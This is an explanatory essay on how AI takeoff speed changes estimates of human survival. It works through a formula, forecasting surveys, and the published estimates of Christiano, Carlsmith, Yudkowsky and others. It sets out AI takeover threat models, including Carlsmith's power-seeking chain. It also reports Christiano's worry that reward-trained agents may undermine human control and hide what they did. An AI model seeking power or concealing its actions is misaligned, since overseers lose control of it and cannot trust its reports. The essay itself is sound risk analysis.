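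It falls by nine percentage points because P(fast) rose by 30 points and her two survival rates are 30 points apart, and 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09. The same rule works for any numbers:

change in P(survive) = change in P(fast) × [P(survive if fast) − P(survive if slow)]

Someone who thinks the two survival rates are equal therefore shouldn't change her estimate of survival in response to news about speed. The table shows how five hypothetical forecasters should respond to the same news.

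| Survival if fast | Survival if slow | Overall, P(fast) = 30% | Overall, P(fast) = 60% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 81% | 72% | −9 points |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | none |
| 5% | 10% | 8.5% | 7% | −1.5 points |
| 97% | 99% | 98.4% | 97.8% | −0.6 points |
| 90% | 80% | 83% | 86% | +3 points |

The survival estimates of the pessimist in the third row and the optimist in the fourth hardly change. But the optimist's estimated chance of extinction rises from 1.6 to 2.2 percent, an increase of more than a third, which a government might reasonably care about. The last row could represent the views of someone who expects the great powers to fight a war during a slow takeoff.

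The formula leaves out at least two complications. First, "fast" covers takeoffs lasting anywhere from an afternoon to several months, so P(survive if fast) is an average. Evidence that ruled out an afternoon takeoff would raise that average even if P(fast) stayed the same. Second, the reason AI progress speeds up can change the chance of survival at any given speed. AI systems that speed up progress because they have become excellent researchers may also be better at alignment research, but people's chances get worse if the speedup comes from a company no longer testing its models properly.

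### What forecasting panels have estimated

To fill in the formula from a survey, researchers would need the same people to estimate the chance of a fast takeoff, the chance of surviving one, and the chance of surviving a slower one. None of the main surveys has published all three estimates.

The closest figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute report on a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some panelists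 thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before anything so deadly could happen.

However, the two scenarios describe how capable AI is in 2030, not how long takeoff lasts. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work in the rapid one. AI might reach human level in 2029 and then take fifteen years to become superintelligent, or it might still be an assistant in 2030 and become superintelligent within one week in 2045. Some of the difference between the 2 and 10 percent estimates may also come from panelists who doubt that very powerful AI will arrive this century if progress is slow.

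If we put the LEAP figures into the formula anyway, a 30-percentage-point rise in the chance of rapid progress adds 2.4 points to the chance of catastrophe. This estimate is rough because progress could also fall between the two scenarios, and because the two medians may not match any one panelist's beliefs.

The chance of rapid progress is also hard to get from LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gives a figure of 23 percent for the rapid scenario, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that panelists had estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events, rather than the probability of that scenario. One panelist might expect a muddled outcome in which 23 percent of the panel votes for "rapid". Another might see a 23 percent chance of progress so obviously rapid that everybody votes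 for it. Both would answer 23 percent, although the first sees almost no chance of clearly rapid progress. The institute has since corrected its wording.

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive don't show whether takeoff will be fast or slow after that. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert expected AI to outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work by 2050, assuming it does so this century.

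A catastrophe that kills 10 percent of people is also very different from extinction, since it could leave more than seven billion survivors. The institute asked about both in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe of that size by 2100 was 2.13 percent, more than five times their median of 0.38 percent for human extinction caused by AI. The AI experts' median for extinction was 3 percent.

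These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, because they closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When superforecasters assumed, in a follow-up question, that AI of roughly human ability or greater would arrive by 2070, their estimates of the chance of extinction rose more than fourfold, to about 1 percent. The question did not specify how fast AI would improve after it arrived. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, wrote afterwards that he would have liked to spend more of the tournament on a few central disagreements, including how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

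The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has questions on both speed and extinction, but it doesn't connect them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences. One question set out an argument for an intelligence explosion, which was that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. More than half of those who answered thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct.

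Other questions in the survey asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent when the question was about AI advances in general and 10 percent when it was about people's inability to control AI, even though the general question includes the specific one. Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but the difference suggests that many had no settled number in mind before they were asked. The public may be even more sensitive to wording. In research connected with the 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of the probability of extinction fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the format of the question changed.

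The 2023 survey also asked researchers whether faster or slower AI progress over the next five years would be best for humanity's future, and they disagreed. Their answers relate speed to outcome, but they don't estimate the chance that humans would survive a fast takeoff.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) includes survey results from 2012 and 2013 that give some indication of how beliefs about speed and outcome go together. Researchers asked four groups about both. The figures for superintelligence within two years are medians, and those for existential catastrophe appear to be averages.

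| Group | Superintelligence within two years of human-level AI | Existential catastrophe in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on artificial general intelligence | 15% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 18% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 5% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 5% | 8% |

The groups that thought a fast takeoff was likelier also thought catastrophe was likelier, but their views on speed alone can't explain the differences in risk. The first group's probability of a fast takeoff is 10 points higher than the Greek association's. By the formula, this could add at most 10 points to the risk, even if a fast takeoff always ended in catastrophe and a slow one never did, but the actual difference is 18 points. Although medians and averages aren't exactly comparable, the groups probably also disagreed about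 how dangerous AI would be at a given speed.

METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute on what would follow if AI could do AI research. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate in various hypothetical cases, and how this would affect society. A similar survey with more participants and two more questions, about survival, could provide all the inputs for the formula.

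### Limits on what a forecaster can believe

Even an overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe limits what someone can consistently believe about a fast takeoff. The chance of a fast takeoff, multiplied by the chance that it would end in catastrophe, can't be more than that estimate.

Anyone who gives a very low estimate of existential risk from AI must think that a fast takeoff is either very unlikely or very likely to avoid catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to work out why. The concerned participants put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. A sceptic who saw a 10 percent chance of a fast takeoff by 2100 would have to think it had at least a 98.8 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.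 If she thought a fast takeoff had a 50 percent chance of causing one, she could put the chance of a fast takeoff at no more than 0.24 percent. Either belief could be right, but she would need an argument for it.

The same check applies to very high estimates. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent. If he gives a slow takeoff even a 10 percent chance of happening, his estimate implies that people would have at most a 0.1 percent chance of surviving it. That is consistent with his view that nobody could control any superintelligence, which would apply at any takeoff speed. But his proofs rule out only complete prediction and complete explanation, and they fall far short of showing that people would fail 999 times in a thousand.

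Some forecasts of extinction may be too low because wrongly predicting survival would not hurt a forecaster's reputation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes the warning that forecasters can safely predict survival because "points won't matter if everybody dies". It also reports that the average estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, from any cause.

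### Estimates that depend on speed, and some that don't

Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff, but speed has little effect on his conclusion. *The Problem*, which he wrote with colleagues at MIRI, calls human extinction "the expected outcome" if people build superintelligence with anything like current methods. He also argues that a gradual takeoff would still end in one untested step that people might not survive. He therefore resembles the pessimist in the third row of the table. Critics such as Collier and Shlegeris disagree with him about both speed and the gap between the survival rates.

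Hanson's main disagreement with Yudkowsky is about P(fast). If AI improves through thousands of small insights at many competing companies, a single machine is unlikely to race ahead of everyone else. Somebody who agrees with Hanson can accept that a sudden takeoff would be extremely dangerous and still be fairly optimistic overall. In an invented example, if she puts the chance of survival at 20 percent in a fast takeoff and 95 percent in a slow one, and P(fast) at 5 percent, her overall estimate is 91 percent. She should be quick to revise that estimate if she learns more about takeoff speed, because her two survival rates are 75 points apart. If P(fast) rose to 40 percent, her estimate would drop to 65 percent.

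Carlsmith reached his estimate without a separate number for speed. In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he divided the danger up to 2070 into six claims and gave each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it were true:

- People can build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals (65 percent).
- They have strong incentives to do so (80 percent).
- Aligning these systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40 percent).
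- Some misaligned systems seek power in very damaging ways (65 percent).
- This grows until people have permanently lost power (40 percent).
- That amounts to an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

The product is about 5 percent, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He didn't think the danger required a fast takeoff. In his model, speed mostly affects the probability of the fifth claim, because people have less time to stop a system that has started to misbehave. If a fast takeoff doubled that probability to 80 percent and left the others alone, the total would double to about 10 percent. A fast takeoff might also raise the probability of the third claim, since alignment is harder with less time to work on it.

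Christiano has publicly become more worried as a fast takeoff has come to look more likely. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long expected AI to take off fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (September 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three.

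The main reasons he gave were a possible intelligence explosion and the way companies train AI. He thought that within six months of fully automating AI research, algorithms might improve more than they had in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. He also thought that training AI agents to get as much reward as possible might motivate them to undermine human control and hide what they had done, and that recent incidents had shown this wasn't just theoretical. The first reason mostly concerns P(fast). The second would lower people's chances in a slow takeoff too, so speed doesn't explain all of his concern.

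By November, two months later, Christiano's estimate was higher. He told Patel (2026), in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless they slowed down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

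Christiano didn't estimate the chance of an AI takeover if superintelligence arrives within a year, but these numbers imply one. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, then a one in three chance of superintelligence and a takeover risk well above 10 percent put that chance well above 30 percent. This is consistent with his view, in Patel's summary, that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Christiano hopes that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

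Christiano also gave a conditional estimate in a lecture in Toronto that month, which he began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called the takeover "something like a coin flip" over that period if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the real chance was lower because governments would slow development down. The formula needs a conditional estimate like this, but Christiano's depends on how hard developers push rather than on how long takeoff lasts. Developers might push as hard as they can and still get a slow takeoff if computing power ran short or the returns to research were low.

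In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert, which is close to P(fast). Erdil put it at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent. These are estimates of a fast takeoff that also comes soon, so either of them could consistently give a higher chance to a fast takeoff at some later date.

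They agreed that the difference between their estimates wasn't huge, and the formula supports this. With survival rates of 60 and 90 percent, a 30-point disagreement about P(fast) produces only a nine-point disagreement about survival. They also disagreed about how well AI systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, which could easily matter more. If P(fast) is 50 percent, two people who put survival in a fast takeoff at 30 and 90 percent will be 30 points apart overall, even if they agree about everything else.

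Many of the best-known estimates are single numbers, so they can't be divided this way. Axios lists around 20 percent for Elon Musk and 10 to 25 percent for Amodei. *The Economics of p(doom)* tries to reproduce both men's figures by multiplying and adding four component probabilities, and arrives at similar totals from very different components. One component is 0.3 in the scenario named after Amodei's writing and 0.8 in Musk's. The component values are illustrative, and the paper notes that nobody had yet asked experts for their own.

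Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of doom at 10 to 20 percent. He told CNN that anybody who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". If he is right, we should pay more attention to people's reasons than to their exact numbers. The formula is still useful for checking whether the guesses are consistent with each other.

### Counting one danger three times

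Speed, incomprehension and lost control are separate steps in the pessimistic argument, which makes it easy to count the same danger more than once. Suppose someone gives each a 30 percent chance of killing everyone. If the three were independent, people would survive only 34 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

But speed and incomprehension are dangerous mostly because they make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and losing control is deadly only if the AI then does something that kills people. If the three 30 percent estimates all describe this one chain of events, the chance of survival is 70 percent.

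Sceptics can make the opposite mistake with the same steps. Suppose a sceptic says doom requires a fast takeoff, an AI that people can't understand, a loss of control and an AI with deadly aims. He gives each a 50 percent chance and multiplies them to get about 6 percent. This also treats the steps as independent. A fast takeoff makes people less likely to understand the AI, and if they are rushed and don't understand it, they are more likely to lose control. If those two steps are given 80 and 90 percent instead, the product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 18 percent.

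The chain also leaves out other ways people might die. If a slow takeoff has a 50% chance of happening, people lose control in one out of five, and the AI has deadly aims half the time, slow takeoffs add another 5 percentage points to the risk of death (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). Yudkowsky calls a version of this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people list many steps, give each a middling probability and end up with a tiny product. Carlsmith's method avoids part of the problem because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier claims are true. But he still has to imagine clearly a world in which the first five claims are all true, which isn't easy.

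People can also count speed twice by adjusting an estimate that already includes it. The invented forecaster's 81 percent already allows for a 30 percent chance of a fast takeoff. If she learns for certain that takeoff will be fast, her estimate should fall to 60 percent. She would be wrong to multiply 81 percent by 60 percent and get 49 percent. Similarly, adding to Christiano's 15 percent from September to account for an intelligence explosion would count that risk twice, because it was one of his main reasons for the number. Starting estimates based on species that died out after humans arrived also include some of the effect of speed, since hunters learned much faster than their prey could evolve.

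Several forecasts can also amount to less evidence than they seem to. Participants in the 2022 tournament received a list of seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5 percent. The experts' median was 3 percent, and some of its agreement with the earlier estimates may have come from the list. Likewise, if many forecasters raise their estimates after reading the same METR assessment, they are all responding to one piece of evidence.

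### Takeover and extinction

Most of these estimates cover more than human extinction. The LEAP figures concern the deaths of a tenth of humanity, and the AI researchers' figures count both extinction and permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith's 5 percent is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which people could survive. Amodei's range is for a "catastrophic outcome".

To get from takeover to extinction requires another step:

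P(extinction through takeover) = P(takeover) × P(extinction if takeover)

In Toronto, Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the transition or soon afterwards, but he considered a takeover terrible even if nobody died, because it would end human self-determination.

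In April 2023 he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11 percent. If he still thought that about half of takeovers would kill most people, his 10 percent for the coming year would mean a 5 percent chance of most people dying. The chance of extinction would be lower still, since hundreds of millions could survive even if most people died.

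Reports of Christiano's views often blur the distinction between an AI takeover, the death of most people and human extinction. The subtitle of *Driverless* is "AI will probably kill most of us", but in the lecture he put the chance of even a takeover at about 50 percent, and only if development went as fast as possible. He also said that an AI accident was the most likely reason that most people in the room would die, but when there are many possible causes of death, the most likely one can have a chance well below 50 percent. Semafor presents his warning about losing control under a headline about human extinction, though he said that "most people could die".

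Researchers make similar slips. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, with about 10 percentage points due to AI. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, which includes extinction but also a collapse of civilisation or a tyranny that people never escape.

A fast takeoff probably makes people more likely to lose control, but it doesn't obviously make an AI that has taken control more likely to kill them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fast takeoff has a 60 percent chance of ending in AI takeover and a slow one has a 30 percent chance, and that a third of takeovers end in extinction at either speed. If the chance of a fast takeoff rises from 30 to 60 percent, the chance of a takeover rises from 39 to 48 percent, but the chance of extinction rises only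 from 13 to 16 percent.
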